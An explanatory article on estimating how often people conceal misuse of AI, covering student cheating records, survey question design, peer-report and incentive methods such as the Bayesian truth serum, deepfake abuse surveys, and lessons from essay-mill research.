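# Measuring how often AI misuse happens when users hide it

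## What is being counted, and why caught cases fall short

AI misuse is the use of an AI system in a way that causes harm or breaks a rule that applies to the user. The term covers a student who hands in a chatbot's essay on a course that forbids it, a person who has a chatbot answer paid online surveys, and a criminal who has a model write code to break into a computer system. Prevalence is the share of a given group that misuses AI in a given period, such as the share of a university's students who broke its AI rules in the last academic year. Universities need that figure to decide how to examine students, and researchers need it to know whether they can trust their data. AI companies and governments need it to judge how much harm gets past the safeguards.

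People who misuse AI have good reason to hide it. Concealed use is use that the user does not disclose and would deny or leave out if asked. Most of the evidence on how to estimate it comes from student cheating and paid online research, where the behavior is common and outsiders can study it without an AI company's cooperation.

### The choice of unit

The same group of students can have several different rates of AI misuse, depending on what one counts. Suppose a university has 10,000 students, each of whom hands in eight pieces of work a year. Of these students, 3,000 have broken the AI rules at least once since they enrolled (30%), and 2,000 have done so this year (20%). If 1,500 of those 2,000 broke the rules in one submission and 500 did so in five, then 4,000 of the year's 80,000 submissions break the rules (5%). And if half of all students used AI for any purpose this year, 40% of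 AI users broke the rules.

The unit also affects whether misuse appears to be rising. If the 500 regulars misuse AI on all eight pieces of work next year instead of five, the share of submissions affected rises from 5% to almost 7%, while the share of students stays at 20%. A university should count submissions to decide how far to trust its marks, and students to decide how many it needs to talk to.

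Official statistics have the same problem. Ofqual regulates the exams that pupils in England take at about 16 and 18. Its *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports 5,025 proven malpractice cases involving students in summer 2025, a small part of which involved AI. It also reports that 4,735 students received at least one penalty and that there were 17.5 million entries, each being one student taking one component of a qualification. Ofqual warns against dividing cases by entries, since one case can involve several students or components.

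### How a case escapes the count

A case of misuse can go uncounted because nobody catches it, the user does not admit it, or the user does not see it as misuse.

For a case to be caught and counted, a marker has to suspect AI use, decide to report it and convince a panel, and the university then has to record the outcome under a heading that mentions AI. Convincing the panel is often the hardest step, because the marker has no copied source to compare with the essay. Igor Chirikov, a higher education researcher at Berkeley, told Maya Kapoor in a 2026 interview for the University of California that staff may spend a long time trying to prove AI use, whereas evidence of plagiarism is easier to collect. Detectors, the programs that label a text as AI-written, miss some cases and wrongly flag some honest students' work.

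Surveying students directly avoids relying on markers to detect misuse, but the results are subject to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. This bias lowers admissions of any behavior that people disapprove of. Fear of punishment is only part of the reason. Some respondents will understate their misuse even on an anonymous form because they don't want to think of themselves as cheats.

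The remaining problem is that people can answer wrongly without being dishonest. Chirikov and his colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities in spring 2024, using an indirect method meant to make honest answers easier. But he told Kapoor that "students still had to recognize when their use was not allowed", which he called challenging. Some courses permitted AI even in exams and others banned it completely, while ordinary grammar tools offered a full rewrite in one click. British students face similar confusion. An audit by the Higher Education Policy Institute found that two-fifths of UK universities have no publicly accessible AI policy, according to Times Higher Education's *University AI policies 'promise support but deliver surveillance'* (2026). A student who has never seen the rule can answer "no" in good faith, and a nervous one may confess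 to something the course allowed. Privacy and payment for honesty can't prevent either mistake, so both can affect any method that relies on people's own answers.

### Chance error and untruthful answers

A survey of only some of the people also has chance error. If 400 randomly chosen students at the invented university all answer truthfully, about 20% will say they broke the rules this year, though one sample might give 18% and another 23%. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For a simple percentage, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people who answer. Here it is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02, or two percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 16% to 24%. If the researcher repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. Halving the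 standard error requires four times as many respondents.

All of this assumes truthful answers. If half of the rule-breakers deny breaking the rules, the survey will come out at around 10%, with a standard error of 1.5 points and an interval of 7% to 13%, well below the true 20%. Asking more people would not correct this error. With 40,000 respondents from many universities like this one, the interval would narrow to between 9.7% and 10.3%, but the estimate would still be about 10 points too low.

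### Recorded university cases

Disciplinary records are a natural place to start because many universities already keep them and someone has examined the evidence in each case. The Guardian surveyed UK universities and found 5.1 proven cases of AI cheating per 1,000 students in 2023-24, up from 1.6 a year earlier.

Recorded cases have also risen elsewhere, according to newer figures. The University of New South Wales in Sydney (UNSW, 2025) recorded 530 cases of AI misuse in 2024, up from 166 in 2023. The university put its 2,274 misconduct cases of all kinds at about 2.8% of its students, so the AI cases work out at roughly 6.5 per 1,000 students. In Sweden, *AI cheating among students more than doubled* (2025), an article in the university teachers' magazine Universitetsläraren, reports 467 suspensions for AI cheating at 35 institutions in 2025, before the year had ended, compared with 207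 in all of 2024.

The numbers for school exams are much lower. Ofqual counted 100 proven cases of AI plagiarism in summer 2025, or about 0.07 per 1,000 among nearly 1.4 million students, and 85 the summer before. Most of those students' marks come from supervised exams, where it is hard to use a chatbot. FE Week (2026) reported 320 AI cases in a year in a group of vocational qualifications, which rely more on coursework.

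All these rates are far below what students themselves report. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students 'believe AI-assisted work will go undetected'* (2025) describes a YouGov poll in which one in seven UK undergraduates admitted to submitting work that AI had partly or wholly produced. That is nearly thirty times the Guardian's rate, but the comparison is rough because the poll covered any past use, the Guardian counted cases in one year, and some of the admitted use may have been within the rules.

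Records of caught cases cannot show on their own whether a rise comes from more cheating, more detection, or both. Leaving aside wrongful findings, the recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of true cases that end up in the record. If 20% of students cheat in a year and one in forty of them ends up with a proven case, the record shows 5 per 1,000. The Guardian's figure roughly tripled in a year. That could have happened because cheating tripled while universities caught the same share of it, because cheating stayed the same while they caught three times the share, or because both grew by about 80%.

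People who work with the records tend to think that both misuse and reporting have grown. Karin Axelsson, pro-vice-chancellor of Linköping University, told Universitetsläraren that more students are using AI in forbidden ways, and that teachers have become more aware of cheating and perhaps more likely to report it. Stockholm University, the country's largest, has the most suspensions in Sweden. The chair of its disciplinary committee said that its efforts to warn teachers about AI might also have had an effect. At UNSW, reports of low-level plagiarism and poor scholarship more than doubled in 2024, which the university attributed mainly to better detection and recording. A drop in cases is just as hard to interpret. The University of Sydney reports on its *academic integrity* page that breaches of all kinds fell in 2024, but that the office in charge suspects under-detection and under-reporting.

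Changes in rules and categories also affect the counts. Deakin University's *2024 Deakin student academic integrity report* shows plagiarism cases falling from 278 to 136 in a year, in part because the Australian university had introduced an early intervention that teaches students instead of charging them. Over the same year, cases of falsified or misrepresented data rose from 49 to 246, largely because AI misuse was recorded there. Anyone looking for AI cheating under "plagiarism" would have seen a decline. The English school figures show a similar shift. AI accounted for 55% of plagiarism cases in 2024 and 75% in 2025, but the number of AI cases rose by only 15, which means that other plagiarism roughly halved. Pupils may have switched from copying to using chatbots, or examiners may now suspect AI first when a script reads oddly.

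Differences between universities are even harder to take at face value. In 2024 the trade magazine Times Higher Education sent freedom of information requests to the 24 members of the Russell Group, an association of leading British research universities. Its article *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024) reports the replies, which cover the academic year 2023-24. Sheffield had 92 suspected cases and penalized 79 students. Glasgow had 130 suspected cases and had so far imposed 78 penalties, with investigations still open. At Queen Mary in London, all 89 suspected cases led to a penalty. Queen's University Belfast reported no suspected cases in two years. Southampton did not identify AI cases within its misconduct figures, and Cardiff and Warwick left misconduct to departments and schools and could not easily total the cases. Thomas Lancaster, an academic integrity specialist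 at Imperial College London, told the magazine that an absence of recorded cases "does not mean there are no academic integrity breaches".

His own university, Imperial College London, lists 2 proven cases for 2023-24 and 12 for 2024-25 in *Use of AI in Academic Misconduct Cases*. Sheffield is larger, but nowhere near forty times larger. Averages hide this unevenness, and the counts behind them may be incomplete. Among the Russell Group universities that kept such records, the student newspaper The Boar (2025) found an average of 74 students investigated and 51 punished, out of more than 20,000 undergraduates, and most of these universities said that departments might have pursued further cases on their own.

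Which cases are recorded also depends on how misconduct is proven. *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), from the higher education news site Wonkhe, reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities and found that they increasingly rely on declarations, vivas (oral examinations) and admissions. The first AI warning in Sweden, at Uppsala University in 2023, likewise went to a student who had admitted using ChatGPT. To the extent that proof depends on an admission, the record includes students who confess under questioning and leaves out those who don't, who are the hidden users a prevalence estimate most needs to count.

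Criminologists have faced this problem for decades. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* describes police records as a better indicator of police activity than of trends in crime. Most burglary victims go to the police, because insurers typically want a crime reference number, while many fraud victims never do. The usual solution is a household survey that asks people what crimes they have suffered. According to the Office for National Statistics, such a survey picks up unreported crimes and is not affected by changes in police recording. But surveys only partly solve the problem for AI misuse. Crime surveys question victims, who seldom have much to hide, but an AI-written essay has no victim who knows about it, so the survey has to question the offender.

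The evidence of more serious misuse is similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites AI companies' own analyses as a sign that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. A company can analyze only the cases it notices, so its findings can show that such attacks happen but not how often.

### Judging a method

Four questions apply to any method of estimating concealed use. Whom does it cover, and whom does it miss? What does it assume about honesty? How precise is it, given that methods that protect respondents often have larger standard errors? Has anyone tested it on a group in which researchers independently knew who had engaged in the behavior?

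Disciplinary records have reasonably good coverage, at least where a university keeps them centrally. But they depend heavily on students' honesty once admissions of guilt become the main form of proof. A full count has no sampling error, though at a college with only a handful of cases, the rate will vary widely from year to year by chance. The records can't be checked against the true number of cases because a university doesn't know how many it missed. To find out, someone would have to include work known to be AI-written among the submissions, without telling the markers, and see how much of it they report.

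## What people admit about themselves and say about others

It is cheap to ask people outright whether they have misused AI, which survey researchers call a direct question. The answers depend on the behavior named in the question as well as on the respondent's honesty.

### Asking about acts

One in seven British undergraduates admitted handing in AI-produced work in a YouGov poll. YouGov gave students a list of possible uses of AI and asked which ones applied to them, without asking them to judge whether they had cheated. It polled 1,027 home students in June and July 2025, according to Times Higher Education. Two-thirds (66%) said they used AI for their degree. Of all those polled, 3% had used it to create the whole of "a piece of work that counted towards your pass/fail grade" and submitted it unedited, 8% had done the same but edited the result, and 13% had used AI to create sections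 of graded work. The total is 15% because some students had done more than one of these.

YouGov also asked which uses were acceptable. Of the students who had done one of these three things, between 41% and 58%, depending on the act, called it unacceptable. Many of the rest could have honestly said no if asked "Have you used AI to cheat?" Although 13% of students had AI write sections of their work, only 5% to 8% of students would have admitted to it in response to that question, even if everyone answered honestly.

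Naming the act removes that problem, but the 15% may include work that lecturers had allowed. The poll can't show whether this raises the figure more than students' concealment lowers it.

The form of a question can affect how many people report using AI, even when nobody forbids the use. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) covers 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, surveyed for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI) in December 2025. The survey listed ways of using AI to prepare assessed work and asked "which of the following have you ever done?" At least one use was reported by 94% of students, compared with the 66% who told YouGov that they used AI for their degree. A quarter said they had edited AI-generated text and put it into assessed work, and 12% said they had put it in directly.

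Students are unlikely to have taken up AI that quickly between the summer and December. HEPI's previous survey had already found 88% using it for assessments before YouGov began its poll (Freeman, 2025). HEPI and YouGov used different samples, and YouGov left out international students, but the checklist probably explains much of the difference. A student who once asked a chatbot to explain a concept may not think of that as using AI for a degree, but will still tick "explain concepts" on a list.

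YouGov's misuse percentages for all students assume that everyone who denied using AI for their degree committed none of the three acts. If 94% of students really used it, and the users who denied it behaved like those who admitted it, the 15% would become about 22%. The users who denied it probably misuse AI less than those who readily admit using it, so the right correction is likely to be smaller.

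An imprecise summary can distort a figure as much as an imprecise question. Freeman wrote in the summary that 18% of students had included AI-generated text directly in their work, but Stephenson and Armstrong give 8% for that answer in the same survey. In their chart, 18% is the share of students who had generated text and then edited it with a digital tool.

### Who answers, and who tells the truth

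In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses*, Delphino (2025) tested whether students would admit breaking a rule. An anonymous survey went to about 120 students on a course in Georgia Tech's online master's program. It took about five minutes and required only clicks. The main question asked how many times students had used AI tools to generate code for an assignment "when it was not allowed by the professor", with answers from "never" to "many times". Of the 49 students who gave usable answers, 14 (29%) admitted doing so at least once.

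Delphino concluded that students are not shy about admitting this kind of misconduct in anonymous surveys. The result shows that some students will admit it, but nobody knows how many had done it, so the 14 who admitted it could be nearly all of the rule-breakers or only half of them.

The figure also leaves out most of the class. The rate for the whole class would be 12% if none of the other 71 or so students had broken the rule, and 71% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true rate could be far from 28% even if all 49 respondents answered honestly. Students who had something to hide may have ignored the invitation, and so may students who had never used AI and thought the survey didn't concern them.

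The survey ended with an invitation for students who had admitted misuse to do a 15-minute voice interview, which would count towards class participation. Delphino reports that 15 students received the invitation. Three said yes, and one sent the email needed to arrange it. Some of the others may have been busy, but sending the email also meant giving up anonymity. Disciplinary panels that rely on confessions ask students to give up much more than anonymity.

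The one interview also showed a weakness in the question. The student had admitted using AI when it was not allowed, but said they hadn't disclosed it because "there was no policy". Including the rule in the question ties the answer more closely to misuse, but only if students know the rule.

Delphino asked "how many times" instead of "have you ever" to make an admission easier. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people shade their answers to look good, reports mixed evidence for such forgiving wording. Some studies found more admissions when the question suggested that the behavior was common or excusable. Another tested forgiving wording on four sensitive topics and found no consistent difference. A preamble that is too explicit can backfire by drawing attention to how sensitive the topic is.

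The review also gives an idea of how much people deny, because it includes studies that checked people's answers against what they had actually done. In a study of Ugandan businesses, 85% of the tax evaders denied evading tax. In some studies of social security fraud and of cheating in online experiments, self-reports were less than half the true number. Students asked whether they had ever failed a class answered much more accurately. People rarely admitted to things they had not done, so a direct question about disapproved behavior will usually produce an underestimate.

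It is harder to say how large the underestimate is for AI cheating. Nguyen and Goto (2024) used an indirect method with students in Vietnam and found almost three times the rate that students admitted directly (*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*).

Students who hide their AI use from a lecturer may still admit it to a researcher. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) describes a survey that asked students how far they agreed with statements such as "I intend to conceal my use of AI tools in coursework." Average agreement with these statements was 3.67, higher than the 3.05 for statements that other people supported their use of AI. This average can't be converted into a share of students, but it suggests that many are willing to report in a survey that they plan to hide their AI use from teachers.

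### Asking students about each other

A student who won't admit to using AI may still say that classmates use it. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago for *Underreporting of AI use*. About 60% said they used AI, while 90% said the average student did. The questions covered use with or without permission, so neither figure is a rate of cheating.

Imas, an economist, explained the reasoning in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025). People feel bad about admitting certain things but not about attributing them to friends. If they judge others partly by their own conduct, which psychologists call projection, their answers about friends will reveal what they hid about themselves. The University of Chicago's account of the study adds that every respondent is also one of the peers, so the two questions should give the same figure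 across the whole group, and if they don't, at least one figure is inaccurate.

Imas thinks the direct answers are wrong. When pressed for a number, he estimated true use at 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on laptops when he walks to the back of his classroom. He acknowledged that nobody can be sure without data on what students do on their computers.

The rival explanation is that students overestimate each other's AI use. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, points out that students constantly hear about ChatGPT and see it on other people's screens, which can make its use look universal. Research on student drinking, drug use and casual sex has often found the same gap between what students say about themselves and what they believe about others, and researchers in those areas commonly conclude that students overestimate how much their peers do these things.

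A little algebra shows why the gap cannot settle the matter. Let *t* be the true share of students who use AI, *d* the share of users who deny it, and *e* the amount by which students overestimate their peers. Assume that non-users answer truthfully and that the peer question measures what students believe *t* to be. The self-reported rate is then *t*(1 − *d*) and the peer estimate is *t* + *e*. The survey supplies two numbers for three unknowns, so many combinations fit, including these:

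| True use (*t*) | Users who deny it (*d*) | Overestimate of peers (*e*) | Self-report | Peer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | one in three | none | 60% | 90% |
| 75% | one in five | 15 points | 60% | 90% |
| 60% | none | 30 points | 60% | 90% |

The 90% is also hard to interpret because, in Imas's description, the question was about a representative friend. If exactly 60% of students used AI and everyone knew it, the typical student would be a user, and all 338 respondents could correctly say so. The peer figure would then be 100% without any lying or misjudgment. This is less of a problem for the questions about frequency. The median answer was that others used AI four to five days a week, whereas the most common answer about oneself was zero to one. But a median and a most common answer can differ in a group with many light users and some heavy ones.

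Ling and colleagues showed the results to a separate group of 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain the gap. Many mentioned shame, or the fear of seeming lazy or unable to do the work alone. One thought instead that a few heavy users had led everyone else to assume that most students were doing it. These answers make underreporting more believable because they show that students see a stigma. But they are again students' opinions about other students, and they can't show how much of the 30-point gap comes from denial.

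Bursztyn and colleagues consider the evidence on questions about other people too scarce for a clear verdict. One encouraging result is that asking people how their social circle would vote predicted election outcomes better than asking how they would vote themselves. The method works best when respondents know the group well and its members are alike. The review recommends naming a specific group and checking how similar respondents think they are to it. "Close friends", for example, is more specific than "the average student" at a large university.

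### Paying for accurate guesses

If students or teachers guess carelessly about others, paying them for accuracy might help. Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Are they just delegating?* with just over a hundred teachers and a similar number of students at German universities. Each group reported its own AI use on six academic tasks, such as writing, coding and translating, and predicted the other group's. Participants answered "How often do you use AI for this task?" on a five-point scale from "never" to "always", then used a slider to indicate how much of the result was their own work and how much was the AI's.

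Students earned an extra €1 if their average prediction of how often teachers used AI matched the teachers' own average. Teachers' reward was a €5 donation to a charity of their choice. The slider had similar bonuses, with €9 for an exact match.

The guesses were still poor, missing the other group's average by about one point on the five-point scale and by 26 points on the 100-point slider. Those figures don't show whether the guesses were too high or too low, but Albers and colleagues report that both groups tended to guess too high. Teachers expected students to use AI very often and to delegate a great deal to it. Students predicted that teachers used AI much as they themselves did.

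The students' guesses about teachers show projection and how it can mislead. Teachers reported using AI less than students did on most tasks, so students who assumed teachers were like themselves guessed wrong. Projection should cause less error among the Chicago students, who were judging their own group.

Albers and colleagues scored every guess against what the other group said about itself, so the payments could not show who was right about actual use. If students understated their AI use, a teacher who guessed the truth would count as having overestimated it and lose the bonus. A teacher who wanted the bonus would have done better to guess what students were likely to admit. Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to think harder, but when the behavior is hidden, researchers also need a correct answer to score the guesses against. The student sample is another limitation. The researchers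 recruited only 47 students through university channels, so the main results come from students on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

### Sexual images made with AI

Direct questions are also the main source of figures on people who use AI to make sexual images of others without consent. This is more serious than most student cheating, and in some countries it is a crime. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. They described "deepfake pornography" to respondents as realistic fake porn in which AI swaps an actor's face for someone else's. Of the respondents, 1.8% said they had committed some form of this abuse and 2.2% said they had been victims.

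With so many respondents, the sampling error is only about 0.1 percentage points before accounting for weighting, and other errors matter far more. The researchers told people the topic at the start, let them leave at any time, and let them answer "prefer not to say". This is proper ethical practice, but it lets perpetrators easily avoid disclosing what they did. Completion rates among people who qualified for the survey ranged from 71% in Belgium to 89% in Australia.

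When a behavior is this rare, mistaken answers can also push the estimate up. If 1% of adults had done it and 1% of everyone else said they had by mistake, the survey estimate would be about 2%, and about half of the people who reported it would not have done it. The same error rate would barely change an estimate of how many students use ChatGPT. Umbach and colleagues removed bots and people who answered too fast, which should have reduced such mistakes.

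Victims have less reason to lie than perpetrators, but their answers measure how many people know they were targeted, not how many people misuse AI. One person can make images of twenty classmates, and some of the twenty may never find out.

*Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026), a newer survey by Umbach's team, found that 3.2% of adults in three countries admitted involvement in AI-generated sexual image abuse, which included creating the images. The increase from 1.8% doesn't show that the abuse became more common, because the countries differed and the tools had changed since 2023. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes the same research and notes that all of the data were self-reports. If many perpetrators see the images as a joke, they may be more willing to admit making them, as long as the question describes the act without calling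 it abuse.

Surveys of teenagers differ widely on how many admit creating deepfake nudes. The Jerusalem Post reports a study of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17, led by Chad Steel of George Mason University, in which 55.3% said they had created at least one "nudified" image. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a report from an American child-protection nonprofit, found that only a limited number of young people admitted creating deepfake nudes. One in ten teenagers knew someone who had been targeted, and 6% said they had been victims. The two surveys seem unlikely to describe the same behavior in similar groups. Steel's figure covers any nudified image, and the newspaper reports the non-consensual cases separately, so 55.3% is not a rate of abuse. Differences in how the researchers recruited respondents may also explain part of the gap.

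*Gender Differences in AI Literacy Workshop Outcomes and Deepfake Engagement* (Renzella, 2026) reports that 10.1% of male and 4.0% of female school students said they had created a deepfake. The question is broad, since a deepfake could be a sexual image of a classmate or a harmless video of a politician singing.

Some surveys ask instead whether young people have heard of an incident. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit, cites a finding that 12% of high school students had heard of non-consensual sexual deepfakes depicting someone connected with their school. All the pupils in a school of a thousand can hear about a single case, so the figure reflects how far news travels much more than how many people make the images.

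### Hidden use at work

Employees also hide AI use, but there is better research on why they do it than on how many do. Office workers interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) were reluctant to discuss their use with people who might judge them, even when they could see that AI use was common around them. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) quotes one respondent who "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Neither study estimates the share of employees who conceal their use.

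A survey that tried to measure concealment would have to specify whom people hide their AI use from. Some respondents in the second study would tell colleagues but not clients that they used AI. Another, a lecturer, kept quiet about a failed AI experiment because some colleagues "are in love with AI". The survey would also need to ask whether the employer forbade the use, because an employee who quietly uses a permitted chatbot to tidy up emails breaks no rule and probably harms nobody.

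The bias can also run the other way. Imas pointed out that where managers want staff to use AI, those who avoid it have a reason to exaggerate, and may report more use for themselves than for their colleagues. The same direct question could therefore overstate AI use where a company rewards it and understate it where a company bans it.

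## What essay-mill research learned about counting hidden cheating

Contract cheating means having a third party do one's assessed work, and essay mills are businesses that sell this service. By the time ChatGPT appeared, researchers had been asking students about contract cheating for more than forty years and had already faced most of the difficulties that AI cheating poses now.

Bought essays, like chatbot essays, are hard to catch because the text is new. Curtis (2023), in *Contract cheating is cheap and not easily detectable*, explains that text-matching software has made blatant copying almost impossible to get away with but can miss newly written assignments. The student and the writer also have no reason to complain, since one wants the grade and the other wants the fee, and the classmates who lose out don't know about the deal.

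Universities caught very few students buying assignments. Guy Curtis, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, gave an example in an interview with the Czech outlet Universitas (*Guy Curtis*). Australia has about 1.5 million students in higher education, so a scandal with 400 convictions involves less than 0.03% of them. Curtis thought the market had to be much bigger, because so many websites were selling assignments and presumably making money.

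### Forty years of surveys

A review published in 2018 gathered the surveys that asked students whether they had paid for an assignment. It found 71 samples in 65 studies, carried out between 1978 and 2016. Of the 54,514 students surveyed, 1,919 (3.52%) said yes.

That average fits some places much better than others. In seven samples nobody admitted buying work, while in one from Ghana 45.8% did. Almost two-fifths of all participants came from two surveys, one of 13,644 Canadian students (1.0% admitted it) and one of 7,421 Americans (0.3%), so the pooled figure is weighted towards North America in the early 2000s.

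The finding that attracted most attention was a rise in the share of students who admitted paying for work, which reached 15.7% in the samples from 2014 onwards. If the same share of the world's 200 million or so students had paid, that would be about 31 million people.

The 15.7% comes from only 12 samples, totaling 2,369 students, and from a different mix of countries than the earlier samples. Ten of the 12 came from Turkey, Georgia, Germany, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines, Ethiopia and Ghana. Of these eight countries, only Iran had an earlier sample in the review. The other two recent samples came from countries surveyed many times before, and neither shows a rise. In the American sample, 0.9% of students admitted it, compared with zero to 10.6% in earlier American samples. In the Australian sample, 3.4% did, well within the earlier Australian range of 0.3% to 6.0%.

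The review tested whether the rise was robust by ordering the samples by date and assigning them alternately to two groups. It found the rise in both. But this method gives both groups the same shift from North America to other countries, so the test cannot separate a change over time from a change in where the samples came from. The review acknowledged that buying work may always have been more common outside North America.

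The survey questions also varied. In Iran, 8.0% of a 2012 sample said that in the last year they had bought essays to hand in, and 21.2% of a 2014 sample said they had paid others to do their homework. Paying a friend to finish a problem sheet would count under the second question but probably not under the first.

Repeating the same questions in the same place is a better way to detect a trend. Curtis told Universitas that three long-running studies show that plagiarism and cheating fell between 1990 and 2019, although his own found little change after 2014. These studies cover many kinds of cheating, and the biggest fall was in copying and pasting, so bought essays could have become more common while the total fell. The rise in the 2018 review is still possible, but showing it would require a different kind of data.

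The review also sharply criticized how the surveys recruited respondents. Fifty of the 71 samples were convenience samples, meaning the researchers took whoever volunteered. Across the 39 samples where the response rate could be calculated or estimated, fewer than 6% of all the people approached responded, though the median rate per sample was 17%. For more than half of the samples, the researchers did not report telling students clearly that their answers would be anonymous.

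Students who have bought essays have more reason than others to ignore such a survey. People who volunteer for surveys also tend to be older, female and better off, while cheating is more common among young men. The review concluded that the true rate was probably higher than the rate students admitted to, and that more convenience surveys, even large ones, would add little.

Curtis and Clare, in *How Prevalent is Contract Cheating*, combined several earlier datasets covering 1,378 students. Overall, 3.5% of the students had ever engaged in contract cheating, with rates from 0.3% to 7.9% in individual samples. Of those who had, 62.5% had done it more than once. That is only about 30 of 48 students, so the percentage is imprecise, but it suggests that the share of students who cheat and the share of submissions that involve cheating need separate estimates.

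Rigby, Burton and colleagues (2015), in *Contract cheating & the market in essays*, gave 90 British students imaginary choices about buying an essay instead of asking about past behavior. The choices varied the price, the quality, the chance of being caught and the penalty. Half the students chose to buy in at least one scenario, and seven chose to buy in all of them. An imaginary purchase costs nothing and carries no risk, so these figures don't measure how many students cheat, but they suggest that many more might if cheating became cheap and safe.

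### Rewarding honest answers

Curtis, McNeill and colleagues then tried to get more truthful answers from the students who did respond. Their 2022 paper, *Moving beyond self-reports to estimate the prevalence of commercial contract cheating*, surveyed 4,098 students at six Australian universities and six independent colleges. The researchers gave a dollar to charity for every student who took part, and the student could nominate the charity, according to Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats 'the tip of the iceberg'* (2021). They told half of the students that truthful answers would lead to higher donations.

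In the half given the incentive, 2.46 times as many students admitted submitting ghost-written work. If the ordinary questions had produced the 2% found in earlier Australian surveys, the incentive would have raised the figure to about 5%, or roughly 100 students instead of 40, which is well beyond a chance difference. After a further calculation, the researchers estimated that 7.9% of students buy and submit assignments, and that 11.4% obtain pre-written work from commercial file-sharing sites, where students upload and download old assignments.

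The researchers could not know who was telling the truth, so they used the Bayesian truth serum, a rule that gives higher scores to answers that turn out more common than respondents predicted. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed it for questions that have no answer key.

Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. For a respondent who chooses answer *k*, the score is:

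score = log(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *x*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of respondents who chose answer *k*, and *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (the *n*th root of the product of *n* predictions). The respondent's own prediction for answer *j* is *p*ⱼ, and the sum runs over all the answers. The first part is positive when an answer is more common than predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, and α sets its weight.

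Suppose 100 students answer the question "Have you ever handed in an assignment you paid for?" and ten say yes. The geometric means of the students' predictions are 5% for yes and 94% for no. One student answers yes and predicts that 8% will say yes and 92% no. With α = 1 and natural logarithms, the first part of her score is log(0.10 / 0.05) = 0.69. The second part is 0.10 × log(0.08 / 0.10) + 0.90 × log(0.92 / 0.90), or about −0.003, so her total is 0.69. If she had answered no, the first part would have been log(0.90 / 0.94) = −0.04 and her total about −0.05, ignoring the small effect of her own answer on the shares.

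She had to answer before knowing any of these numbers, so the method works only if she expects a truthful answer to score best. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain why she should, using the example of people who exaggerate their tax deductions. The same reasoning applies to essays. A student who has bought one has some evidence that students buy essays, so she might put the share at 15%. She knows that most students lack this evidence, so she expects the average guess to be lower, say 5%. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. A student who has never bought an essay might put the share at 3% and expect the buyers to raise the average guess to 5%, so he expects "no" to be more common than predicted. Both expect to score best by telling the truth.

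Psychologists find the same projection from oneself to others when they ask people about their friends. The serum uses it as an incentive to answer honestly, and this works even if the guesses are wrong.

The method does need the other respondents to be honest. Suppose ten of the 100 students have bought an essay but eight of them deny it, while the predictions stay the same. Only 2% now say yes. An honest buyer scores log(0.02 / 0.05) = −0.92 on the first part, and a buyer who lies scores log(0.98 / 0.94) = 0.04. A student therefore does better by lying if they expect the other buyers to lie and people to overestimate how many will confess. Prelec proved that truth-telling is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is truthful, but Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that the game has other equilibria. They also doubt that a real survey will exactly meet the proof's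 remaining assumptions, which include that respondents start from the same beliefs and revise them correctly in light of their own behavior.

Few respondents work any of this out. Researchers usually tell them that an algorithm from MIT, published in the journal *Science*, will assess how truthful their answers are, but leave out the formula.

### From admissions to prevalence

Even with an incentive, some students will deny buying essays, so Curtis and colleagues added a correction. The usual formula comes from a survey of more than 2,000 American psychologists about questionable research practices, such as reporting only the studies that worked. For each practice, the psychologists said whether they had done it, then estimated what share of other psychologists had done it and what share of those would admit it.

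The combined estimate of prevalence is the geometric mean of three separate estimates. The first is *a*, the share of people who admit the practice, which is right if everyone is honest. The second is *g*, the average guess of how many people do it, which is right if people know what their peers do. The third is *a* / *c*, where *c* is the average guess of how many of those who do it would admit it, and this is right if people know how willing their peers are to confess. The combined estimate is therefore the cube root of *a* × *g* × (*a* / *c*).

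*The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia* reports a survey in which 31% of researchers admitted to gift authorship, which means naming someone as an author who did not earn it. Respondents guessed that 40% of their colleagues had done it and that 42% of those would admit it. Dividing the 31% who admitted it by the 42% expected to admit it gives an estimate of about 73%. The combined estimate was 46% (the rounded numbers here give 45%).

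Curtis and colleagues used the same inputs to study essay cheating. According to Times Higher Education, they combined the admissions students made under the incentive with a multiplier for cheats who never confess and students' guesses about how many of their peers cheat.

A good deal depends on those guesses. In the following invented cases 5% of students always admit buying an essay, and only the guesses change:

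| Guess: peers who buy essays (*g*) | Guess: buyers who would admit it (*c*) | Admissions corrected for denial (*a* / *c*) | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 80% | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 40% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 25% | 13.6% |

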